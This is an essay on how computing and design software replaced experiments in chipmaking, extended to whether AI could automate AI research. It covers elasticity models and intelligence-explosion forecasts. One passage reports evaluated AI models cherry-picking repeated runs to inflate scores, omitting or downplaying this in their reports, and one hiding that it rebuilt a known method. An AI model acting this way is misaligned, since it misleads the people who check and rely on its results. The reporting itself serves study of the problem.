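Commercial optimizers are less ambitious and tune the many settings of a layout program. Engineers used to do this by running the program, reading the reports and trying again. Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus run many trials automatically and learn which settings work. In 2023 Synopsys reported that customers had used DSO.ai on 100 commercial designs. This is good evidence that engineers find it useful, but it doesn't show how much better the chips are than ones that experts could have tuned with the same computing power. Independent comparisons are scarce, partly because software licenses often restrict publishing them. Some vendors' figures are forecasts, such as the 30-fold speedup that NVIDIA cites for Synopsys's circuit simulator on its newer GPUs.

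AI agents can now turn a written request for a small design into a finished layout. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an agent from their startup, Verkor, that designed a simple processor in 12 hours from a 219-word document. The agent wrote the RTL and its own tests, then compared the processor's behavior with that of a reference simulator. In one test, the processor ran an instruction that it should have discarded after a jump. The agent found the cause by tracing the error through the recorded signals. It then used open-source software to place and route the circuit, and revised the design when signals arrived too late.

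The processor reached 1.48 gigahertz in simulation, short of the requested 1.6, and its benchmark score was similar to that of a low-end laptop chip from about 15 years ago. Without its fast memory, it covers 2,809 square micrometers, about a 300,000th of the largest area a scanner can expose at once. The agent used an academic model of a 7-nanometer process that no factory runs, so the result doesn't show that the processor would work in silicon.

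Krishna and colleagues also report that the agent sometimes mistakenly treated a hardware description as a program that runs line by line, and once concluded that fewer lines would make the circuit faster. It used timing reports to correct itself. When the request omitted a limit on clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues think experienced architects will still have to guide such systems. In May 2026, *Design Conductor 2.0* described a newer version that took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models.

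Most agents operate existing design software instead of replacing it. *OpenLayout* (2026) divides layout among five agents that plan, run, debug and improve the work by writing scripts. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tests agents on ten complete layouts, the largest with 1.5 million cells, and grades the results with conventional checks of timing and design rules. These checks let an agent find many of its errors without making a wafer, but an agent can't do the same for an etch recipe if the simulator is inaccurate.

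Downing (2026) reports in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the three biggest suppliers of design software now also offer AI agents, though they define "autonomous" differently and their agents still depend on older tools. Synopsys planned to make its platform of seven specialized agents generally available by the end of 2026, according to Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026). In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 83 percent of survey participants reported using AI for verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9 percent called it broadly integrated into their work.

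### Did teams or schedules shrink?

By ITRS's figures, designing a million gates took 250 engineer-years in 1990 and about one in 2011. Design productivity rose 13-fold between 2001 and 2011, but the estimated cost of designing a typical portable chip's hardware still rose by about 70 percent because the chip had so many more gates.

Krishna and colleagues estimate that a new leading-edge design now costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that 75 percent of projects in the 2024 survey were running late, up from about two-thirds historically. The design technology industry's revenue, which includes sales of reusable circuit blocks, rose 12.7 percent in a year to $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to SEMI's *ESD Alliance reports electronic system design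 industry posts 5.7 billion dollars* (2026).

Engineers could not design a modern processor without computers that run on earlier processors. But people still decide what the chip should do, and companies have used most of the effort saved by design software to design larger chips.

Krishna and colleagues, whose company sells a chip-design agent, expect such agents to cut the schedule for the most complex designs to between three and six months. If they are right, the months a wafer spends in the factory will become a much larger part of the total time to produce a chip. A design error found at that stage can add weeks or months, depending on how many layers have to change.

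## What computing saved: a comparison of the cases

Engineers can estimate how much time and money they save by simulating a manufacturing step instead of trying it on a wafer, because they know how long wafer trials take and what they cost. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) published such estimates for technology computer-aided design (TCAD). These estimates are the best direct evidence of how much experimental work computing has replaced in chipmaking, although they rely on the judgment of the software's users.

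### What TCAD users reported

Around 2000, Japan's representatives wanted ITRS to state how much TCAD should save, so that its role would be clear. According to JEITA's *WG10 モデリング＆シミュレーション* (2008), a report from Japan's electronics industry association, ITRS rejected the proposal because no data supported a figure. The Japanese group ran its own survey in 2002. More than 70 engineers and managers from about ten chipmakers, none of them simulation specialists, assessed their most successful uses of TCAD. On average, they estimated that TCAD had cut development time by 26 percent, the number of wafer lots by 30 percent and process options by 34 percent.

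The 2003 edition of ITRS used this survey to set its targets for reducing development cost, which were 35 percent for 2003 to 2005 and 40 percent for 2006 to 2009. Both targets were higher than any of the averages that users had reported.

ITRS repeated the survey in several regions in May and June 2008. JEITA (2009) counted 141 replies, 63 from eight Japanese companies and 78 from Europe, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. ITRS reported more than 130 valid replies. Users answered anonymously, and the organizers did not invite the software's developers. They asked users to think of cases in which TCAD had worked well and to estimate the average savings.

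| Reduction in | Japan, 2002 | Japan, 2008 | All regions, 2008 | All regions, hoped for by 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development time | 26% | 27% | 30% | 39% |
| Development cost | – | 26% | 27% | 37% |
| Wafer lots (2002) or trial wafers and experiments (2008) | 30% | 27–28% | – | – |

The 2009 edition of ITRS gives slightly higher savings, about 32 percent in time and 30 percent in cost. These figures were probably interpolated rather than measured separately. ITRS filled in the years between 2008 and 2012 with a straight line, and a quarter of the way along it, the time saving would be about 32 percent (between 30 and 39) and the cost saving about 30 percent (between 27 and 37). If so, the published figures combine the savings users had experienced with one year of the improvement they hoped for.

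The survey's main weakness is that users judged their own successes. If all development tasks were equally large, and TCAD saved 30 percent on a third of them and nothing on the rest, it would save only 10 percent overall. Simulations that misled engineers could reduce that further. The survey also had no control group, because no company developed the same process both with and without simulation. Users had to imagine how long the work would otherwise have taken.

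ITRS compared two groups of replies collected through different channels, found no significant difference and took this as a sign that the results were statistically valid. The agreement suggests that the averages were stable, but both groups had answered the same question about successes, so they would share the same bias. Other errors may have lowered the averages. ITRS notes that some respondents knew little about using TCAD properly, so they may have gained less from it than they could have. It also explains that the old 40 percent target described what TCAD could save if companies used it well, so the lower figures of 2008 don't mean that TCAD had become less useful.

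ITRS called for better ways to measure the benefit of simulation, partly to help simulation research win funding. But the modeling chapter of the roadmap's 2013 edition no longer lists the table that had contained the savings.

The small change between the two surveys may be more informative than the reported savings, because users probably exaggerated in similar ways both times. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again*, a blog post on research productivity, puts growth in processor performance at 52 percent a year until 2003 and 23 percent a year for some time afterward. At those rates, a processor in 2008 was more than four times as fast as one in 2002, yet the share of time saved in Japan rose by only one percentage point.

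In JEITA's view, simulation improved only as fast as the technology it had to simulate. The accuracy targets in the 2003 ITRS roadmap support this. They required programs to predict the depth of a doped region to within 10 percent of a transistor's gate length, which meant 4.5 nanometers in 2003 and 2 nanometers in 2009. A simulator therefore had to become more than twice as accurate to remain equally useful.

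Of the complaints from Japanese users, 39 percent were about unnatural-looking results and 18 percent were about complicated input formats, which also suggests that speed was not their main concern. JEITA concluded that modelers needed to improve accuracy, software companies needed to make the programs easier to use, and users needed more training.

### A constant saving and a rising cost

If simulation saves a share s of the cost of developing each node, then

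cost with simulation = (1 − s) × cost without simulation

When s stays the same, both costs grow at the same rate. Suppose development without simulation costs 100 at the first node, and each later node costs 1.4 times as much as the one before it.

| Node | Cost without simulation | Cost with a constant 30% saving | Saving needed to keep the cost at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 30% |
| 2 | 140 | 98 | 50% |
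| 3 | 196 | 137 | 64% |
| 4 | 274 | 192 | 74% |
| 5 | 384 | 269 | 82% |

The amount saved grows from 30 to 115, and JEITA says that savings in real development costs grow too. But with or without simulation, the fifth node costs almost four times as much as the first. Simulation delays the increase by about one node, since the second node with simulation costs nearly the same as the first without it.

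Simulation slows the growth in costs only if it saves a larger share at each node. If the saving had risen from 27 to 37 percent in four years, or about two nodes, as users hoped, costs would have grown by a factor of about 1.3 per node instead of 1.4, but only until the share stopped rising.

A constant saving in time has a larger effect because it lets the next node start sooner. If simulation removes 30 percent of the time that each node takes, and nothing else limits the schedule, a node that would have taken 2.9 years takes two. A chipmaker can then complete ten nodes in 20 years instead of seven. If density doubles at each node, its chips will be eight times as dense as they would have been. Progress is faster, but it doesn't accelerate. The eightfold gain is an upper limit, because the users described successful projects rather than whole nodes, and the schedule also depended on when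 new scanners and resists were ready.

### Eighteen times the research effort

Research costs did rise steeply. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In a 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as

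research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

The growth rate comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and is treated as a constant 35 percent a year, compounded continuously. The effective number of researchers is the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, divided by the average income of American men with a college degree. Money spent on machines and materials is therefore included, as the number of graduates it could have hired.

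This measure of effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while growth was assumed to be constant. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, a new 30 percent saving would offset about five years of rising effort.

The factor of 18 depends heavily on which spending counts. If Bloom and colleagues include only the share of each company's research spending that went to semiconductors, as estimated from its patents, the factor falls to 8. With a broader definition it is 26, and for Intel alone it is 347. The Intel figure mostly reflects the company's own growth, since it accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971. In a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues put the overall factor at 75.

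The blog Nintil objects that the data include companies such as Broadcom and Analog Devices, which may have contributed little to the most advanced chips. It repeats the calculation using only TSMC and the equipment makers, which work on making transistors smaller rather than on designing circuits. Their research effort rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. This growth rate is higher than in the original study, so the choice of companies does not explain the decline in productivity.

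Soft Machines argues that the number of transistors is the wrong measure of progress because users care about computing power. Growth in processor performance slowed to 9 percent a year after 2011, while research spending kept rising. The inflation-adjusted spending needed to double performance therefore increased by about 18 percent a year, so the decline in research productivity looks worse than it does when measured by transistor counts.

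A more basic objection is to using exponential growth as the standard. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense after 25 doublings, and finds it unsurprising that the next doubling should take more work than the first. Under the 2017 paper's assumptions, transistor counts doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, so the number of transistors added to a chip each year grew about 3 million-fold. Research effort grew 18-fold, so each unit of research added more than 150,000 times as many transistors per chip in 2014 as in 1971. Whether research became less productive therefore depends on whether one counts doublings or transistors. Doublings are the better measure of what it took to keep Moore's law going, but they don't show that researchers had become less capable.

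*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that, for research in general, companies now obtain more patents per unit of research but grow less for a given number of patents, which differs from the conclusion above. The distinction matters less to a chipmaker than the price of the next doubling, which has risen in either case.

### What the effort would have been without computing

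Even a perfect measure of research effort would not show how much computing had saved. Nintil describes a simple model in which each advance makes the next one harder:

growth = α × A^(−d) × S

Here A is the number of transistors on a chip, S is the research effort, α is a constant and d measures how quickly the work gets harder. Steady growth over 21.5 doublings with an 18-fold increase in effort gives a d of about 0.19. Each doubling then requires about 14 percent more research effort than the one before.

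But better chips also provide better computers for research. If h measures how much they help, the model becomes

growth = α × A^(h − d) × S

The data determine only the difference between d and h, which is 0.19. If d is 0.19 and h is zero, computers did not help, and the industry would have needed 18 times the effort without them too. If d is 0.39 and h is 0.20, the same growth without better computers would have taken about 350 times the effort. Both possibilities fit the data equally well. This measure of effort includes money spent on research computers, so the 18-fold increase already contains some of the cost of computing.

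The same difficulty applies if the saving was constant. If simulation saved 30 percent of the effort in both 1971 and 2014, effort without it would also have risen 18-fold. If it saved nothing in 1971 and 30 percent in 2014, effort without it would have risen 26-fold. Choosing between these two possibilities requires evidence about individual tasks.

### Saving trials or making new things possible

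In some cases computing replaced experiments, and in others it let chipmakers do what they could not have done by experiment.

| Case | What computing replaced | Saved trials or made something possible? | Still needed from wafers | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical proximity correction | Hand corrections and measured tables | Made whole-chip correction possible | Measured test patterns for each new process | Moved to fitting and checking models |
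| Source-mask optimization | Choosing among standard light sources | Made finer single exposures possible | Resist calibration and test prints | Engineers still set the goals and design rules |
| Brion's scanner software | Some scanner tuning and inspection | Both | Regular measurements during production | Fewer places to inspect |
| Inverse lithography | Adjusting the drawn shapes | Made masks possible that nobody would have drawn | Test prints of the new shapes | New work on mask rules and inspection |
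| Mask computation on GPUs | Slower processors | Saved computing time and made harder corrections affordable | The same calibration as before | Engineers wrote rules for conflicting corrections |
| TCAD | Some trial wafers | Mostly saved trials | New calibration for each generation | Simulation engineers joined process teams |
| Design-technology co-optimization | Building each candidate to compare it | Made much wider comparisons possible | Early transistor data and many trials to raise yield | Designers and process engineers worked more closely |
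| Design software | Hand drawing and trial circuits | Both | Transistor measurements and tests of the first chips | Each engineer designed more, and chips grew |

Experiments are a clear substitute for TCAD. To choose among five annealing temperatures, an engineer can process a wafer at each temperature, or simulate all five and process wafers at only the two most promising. Simulating first saves three wafers, and the engineer can check whether those two were the right choices by processing wafers at the other three temperatures.

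Mask correction for a whole chip has no practical substitute of this kind. In principle, a factory could print an uncorrected mask, measure every edge, redraw the mask and repeat. If an electron microscope measured one edge a second, a billion edges would take nearly 32 years, and that would be only the first round for one layer. No chipmaker would have done this, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of wafers mask correction saved. One could ask how many test measurements a fitted model saved compared with a table of corrections, but that saving is only a small part of the model's value.

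Without correction software, chipmakers could have limited themselves to regular layouts, which need only a short table of corrections. They could also have spaced shapes farther apart or printed some layers in several passes. The value of software that makes something possible is therefore the difference between its result and the best alternative. That difference may be an entire product for an irregular layout near the resolution limit, but close to nothing for long parallel lines, where inverse lithography improves little.

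TCAD both reduces the number of trial wafers and lets engineers study effects that they can't isolate on a wafer. An estimate of the wafers saved leaves out most of the second benefit. When Japanese users named the areas in which TCAD had helped them, 16 percent of the answers were about understanding physical phenomena, compared with 22 percent about developing the next generation of technology. Only 10 percent of their answers about what they wanted from TCAD in the future concerned replacing experiments. According to the ITRS, only simulation can examine a wide range of process variations quickly and at relatively low cost.

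In most of these cases, the people whose work was replaced took on other work. The software also depended on scarce researchers. Although computers kept getting faster, in 2009 the ITRS postponed several simulation goals from its 2005 and 2007 editions because the research had received too little money. It called the funding shortage even more severe than the technical problems.

### A cause of progress or a way to keep up

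The case for computing as a self-reinforcing cause of progress starts with its price. Engineers, factories and scanners all became more expensive, but calculation became much cheaper per unit because the industry's own products improved. No other major input to chipmaking became cheaper in this way. At Intel, falling prices nearly offset the growing demand for mask calculation. Better chips made more calculation affordable, which in turn helped produce still better chips.

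This feedback loop could have been powerful without accelerating progress. If each doubling made the next one harder, growth would have slowed unless research effort rose very quickly. Cheaper computing may have supplied much of that extra effort, which would explain how the industry kept doubling transistor counts for decades while research spending rose only 18-fold. Nintil asks why projects should become difficult faster than the tools for them improve. On this view, difficulty hardly outpaced the tools, because they offset most of it.

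The opposing view is that computing was one of many inputs that offset rising difficulty. A chipmaker can't print a modern processor without software, but it also can't print one without lenses, resists or very pure silicon. If removing any one of these would stop production, an input's necessity doesn't show how much of the progress it caused. The effect of adding more computing is more useful evidence. Between 2002 and 2008, TCAD users got much faster computers but reported almost the same savings. IBM tried to use calculation to avoid double patterning at 22 nanometers but still needed double patterning. Mask and source calculation explains at most a third of the shrinking down to the limit of 193-nanometer light.

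The industry needed much more research effort to keep growth steady. If the help from better chips had outweighed the growing difficulty, a constant effort would have produced faster and faster growth. In the simple model, h was therefore smaller than d, which rules out one version of the self-reinforcing view. The data are consistent with a weaker version, in which the help was large but smaller than the difficulty, and also with the help being small.

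What computing saved seems to have depended on the kind of work. In mask correction and circuit design, engineers understood the optics and the logic well, so they could use more computing as soon as they could afford it. Computing fed back strongly into chipmaking in these areas, mostly by doing work that nobody could have done by hand. In process development, faster computers let engineers run more simulations between test wafers but did not supply the measurements those simulations required.

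## How far chipmaking is a model for automating AI research

Both sides of a long-running argument about AI have used chipmaking as an example. One side points out that computers have helped to make better computers for decades without runaway progress. The other replies that people still did the research, and that progress would have been much faster if computers had done the research too.

### Moore's law and self-improving AI

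In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI could rapidly improve its own abilities. A commenter named Tim Tyler objected that such a process already existed. Yudkowsky paraphrased him as saying that Moore's law was recursive because chip engineers use computers.

Yudkowsky answered in *Sustained Strong Recursion* by asking how much the next generation of chips would be delayed if Intel's engineers could use only computers of the kind available in 1998. He compared the engineers with an investor earning compound interest, whose wealth would grow far more slowly if the interest payments were held at their 1998 level. He guessed that the restriction would slow the engineers much less, and that the feedback was therefore weak, but he invited anyone at Intel to correct him.

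At the growth rates used in Soft Machines, a processor in 2008 was about 23 times as fast as one in 1998. According to Intel's records, tapeout of its first 45-nanometer processor took 10 days. If all of that was computing time, the same number of 1998 machines would have needed more than seven months. Intel could have bought more machines or accepted cruder masks, but either would have been expensive. Process development would have been affected less, because process engineers spend much of their time waiting for wafers. Yudkowsky's guess therefore seems reasonable for process development but probably wrong for mask correction.

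In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) returned to Moore's law as one of several kinds of evidence, along with human evolution and the history of chess programs. He wanted to know the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. He proposed that each side state its curve of returns formally, so that everyone could see which historical facts would refute it.

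For chips, Nintil's model can serve as such a curve. With the exponent that fits the data, the growth rate of A, the number of transistors on a chip, is proportional to A^(−0.19) × S, where S is research effort. In the past, S rose because companies spent more on people and equipment. If chips could do the research themselves and S grew in proportion to A, the growth rate would be proportional to A^0.81, and each doubling would take 57 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take 1.14 years and the third 0.65, and A would reach infinity in the model in less than five years.

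Falling research productivity is thus compatible with an explosion, provided that computers can supply the research effort. But the effort in these data includes scanners, wafers and chemicals. A chip that could do an engineer's reasoning would not supply these, and the calculation does not cover the case where they stay scarce.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the argument to a field that needs fewer physical inputs. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems find better algorithms, which make the next AI researchers more capable or let them run on less computing power, without any change in the chips. Those researchers then find still better algorithms. Eth and Davidson argue from the available evidence that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought, a research organization that studies such scenarios,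 distinguishes this from slower loops in which AI improves chip design or increases chip production. Unlike those loops, a software explosion would not have to wait for a factory to make new chips.

### Small training runs and large ones

AI laboratories also replace expensive trials with cheap ones. A large language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining the largest models occupies many thousands of GPUs, so researchers test changes on small models first. They compare the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, at several sizes and extrapolate to larger ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

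The extrapolation can fail much as a simulator can outside its calibrated range. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−0.05) under the old method and as 0.95 × C^(−0.045) under a new one, where C is the amount of computing in multiples of the smallest run.

| Computing used (smallest run = 1) | New method's loss compared with the old |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% lower |
| 100 | 2.8% lower |
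| 28,500 | equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8% higher |

In this hypothetical case, the new method does better in every small test but worse at the scale that matters. Careful researchers would notice its lead shrinking between the first two rows, but only if chance differences between runs were well below 2 percent.

Experimental training runs can be far smaller than the runs that produce released models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared six years of published training methods using runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations. Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be ten million times as large as Patel and Han's largest. They describe their scale as relatively small, and a laboratory would want to repeat the comparison with larger runs before relying on it.

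### Where the comparison breaks down

A process simulator is a set of equations that may leave out something that happens on the wafer, as the early programs left out the silicon atoms knocked loose by an implant. A small training run, by contrast, is a real example of the process being studied, so it includes effects that researchers don't know about, although it can mislead them about what happens at larger scale.

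In AI research, unlike chipmaking, the expensive trial is itself a computation. When processors became cheaper, chipmakers could afford more simulation, but test wafers stayed slow and expensive, and better mask software did not make etching machines cheaper to run. An AI laboratory with cheaper computing can afford more large runs as well as more small ones. Better algorithms have a similar effect. In a 2026 reply to people who expect a shortage of training data to stop progress, Forethought points out that software progress means getting the same capabilities from less computing and less data. An advance that halves the cost of training therefore also halves the cost of repeating last year's experiments.

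Some AI research may still be limited by data, as the simulation of new channel materials is. Patel and Han found that between 2019 and 2025 better training data reduced the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, while better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, data accounts for about two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. However, much of the improvement in data came from extracting and filtering web pages more carefully, which is itself computing. AI research is more like a chip factory when the missing data has to come from people or physical experiments.

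AI might also take over work that chipmaking software never did. Mask programs move edges toward a target that an engineer has set, but they don't evaluate whether the layer should have a different target or whether the circuit needs the layer. In Lam Research's etching game, the algorithms did well only after an expert had specified where to search. An AI doing research would have to choose the question, design the experiment and judge whether the result meant anything. If it could, humans would no longer be the bottleneck that they remained in chip design and process development.

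Software is also quicker to change than a factory. A researcher can edit a training program and start a small run the same day, with no mask to order and no machine to requalify. But the largest runs usually take three to four months, according to outside estimates cited by the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong. That is close to the 14 to 20 weeks that a wafer can spend in an advanced factory. The cycle of AI research could be hundreds of times shorter than that of process development if small runs are usually enough, but it may be no shorter if progress depends on learning from the largest models.

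### What a limited supply of experiments allows

By Amdahl's law, if AI reduces a share s of research time to nothing and the rest stays the same, then

speedup = 1 / (1 − s)

The 30 percent saving that TCAD users reported corresponds to a speedup of at most 1.43 times. A tenfold speedup requires cutting the time by 90 percent, and a hundredfold speedup requires cutting it by 99 percent.

The formula assumes that the remaining work can't change. In practice, a laboratory with plentiful researchers and few GPUs would plan its experiments more carefully, stop bad ones sooner and analyze each result more thoroughly. Economists describe how far one input can make up for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If research labor L and experimental computing K carry equal weight, a standard formula for output is

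output = (½ Lʳ + ½ Kʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2 / (1/L + 1/K). If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, output approaches 2. With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K, so increasing labor alone a hundredfold raises output tenfold.

| Elasticity | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
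| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Small differences in the elasticity have very large effects. When the elasticity σ is below 1, automation can multiply progress by at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. An estimate of 0.7, plus or minus 0.2, would therefore put the ceiling anywhere from 2 to 512.

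The result also depends on the equal weights, which assume that researchers and computing are equally scarce at the start. At an elasticity of 0.5, the maximum speedup is one divided by the weight on computing, so a laboratory that was mainly short of researchers, with a weight of 0.2 on computing, could speed up fivefold instead of twofold. Equal weights can't apply at every starting point, because they would imply that a laboratory with one researcher and a building full of GPUs could at most double its output, however many researchers it hired.

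Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, treats the shortage of computing for experiments as one of the strongest objections to a software explosion. One of its replies is that more capable researchers could learn more from each experiment. In the formula, this would raise K along with L. If every experiment became ten times as informative, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 2 to 20, but an explosion would require experiments to keep becoming more informative.

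Tasks that only humans can do could also be a bottleneck, as well as experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out the computing needed for experiments and models research as a range of tasks that all have to be done, some of them only by humans. In this model, making AI researchers more efficient lets a company run more of them on the same chips, but they have to become more capable to take over the human tasks. Software has similarly taken over one chip design task after another, although engineers still decide what to build.

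### Why estimates of the elasticity disagree

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1 between scientists and computing, then tested how much its results depended on that assumption. If computing replaces scientists less easily than assumed, a company should spend more of its research budget on scientists.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers at leading AI laboratories. They examined how laboratories responded as computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A heavy shift to computing would suggest that the two are good substitutes. In their baseline model, the two are good substitutes, and limited computing would not necessarily stop AI research from accelerating. In a second model,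 which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is about 0, and more researchers would achieve little without more computing.

The same behavior can produce two such different answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, each researcher gets 100 times as much of it, and the largest models also take 100 times as much computing to train.

| Hypothetical laboratory | Computing counted in operations | Computing counted in frontier-scale experiments |
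|---|---|---|
| Amount per researcher | × 100 | unchanged |
| Price relative to pay | ÷ 10 | × 10 |
| Implied elasticity | 2 | 0 |

The price per operation fell, and researchers responded by using far more operations. But the price of an experiment at the scale of the largest model rose tenfold, and the laboratory still ran the same number per researcher. The estimates therefore disagree mainly about whether experiments have to grow with the models. That depends on how AI research works, so better statistics on spending alone won't settle it.

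*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive for this reason and because the data are weak. It proposes an experiment in which laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing and compare their progress. Using AI labor instead of human labor would make the experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

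The survey would have trouble distinguishing between the elasticities that matter. By the formula above, doubling only the researchers raises output by 33 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, by 41 percent at 1 and by 46 percent at 2, so a manager's estimate would have to be accurate to within a few percentage points. TCAD users were asked a simpler question, about projects they had already finished, and probably could not have answered it that precisely. A tenfold increase in researchers would separate the three cases clearly, multiplying output by 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3.

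### AI agents as researchers

In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which directly tested whether AI can invent a training method. Owen and Bye chose a recent method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Each model's task was to develop a new method that beat a strong existing one.

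Neither model's method came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training considerably and achieved only 15 percent at equal running times. Even that improvement seems to have come from existing techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs and kept the best results, which makes a useless method look better by chance. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out.

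Chip engineers know that bad measurements can ruin a fitted resist model, even if they make up only a few percent of the data. But a microscope's errors aren't selected to make the model look good, as an AI's errors might be. If people have to check every result, much of AI's labor is less useful than it appears, and checking could become the new bottleneck.

Newer models, which had probably learned about SDPO in training, did better but didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several experiments failed. Models therefore struggled to carry out an idea as well as to come up with one. The test covers only one invention. It is good evidence about mid-2026 models working alone but weak evidence about 2027 models, since recent models score far better than those of a year earlier,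 according to Owen and Bye.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar judgment from two case studies. The agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on them rejected both results. Agents do make progress when a program can check the answer, as in chip design.

### Has AI research already sped up?

An AI that can't yet do research alone may still speed up the people who do. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues from this figure that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have at least doubled what individual researchers there can do. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The result depends on how much of research is coding and how easily coding can substitute for the rest. If coding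 were a third of the work and the elasticity of substitution were 1, eight times the code would exactly double output. With an elasticity near 0, it would add almost nothing.

METR later estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, which is roughly 2^0.8. That speedup would save about 41 percent of the time, which is more than the 30 percent TCAD users reported but of the same order.

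The estimate sharply changed the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, who belong to a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave this only a 50 percent chance before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

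The forecast depends on AI having caused the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by another LessWrong writer, offers a different cause. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that speedup, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that the same change caused it, only later. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. If this explanation is right, AI's share of the speedup at Anthropic could be far below 80 percent.

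A second piece of evidence comes from OpenAI's measurements of how well its base models, which have had only pretraining, predict a fixed sample of the company's own code (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026) analyzes the results for METR. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about what comes next, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, it falls further in nine months than it would have in five years at the old rate.

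That is a dramatic change, and standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, but gw thinks ordinary research explains most of it. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same despite being nearly three years apart, so the earlier trend is an unusually slow baseline. He also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, and notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

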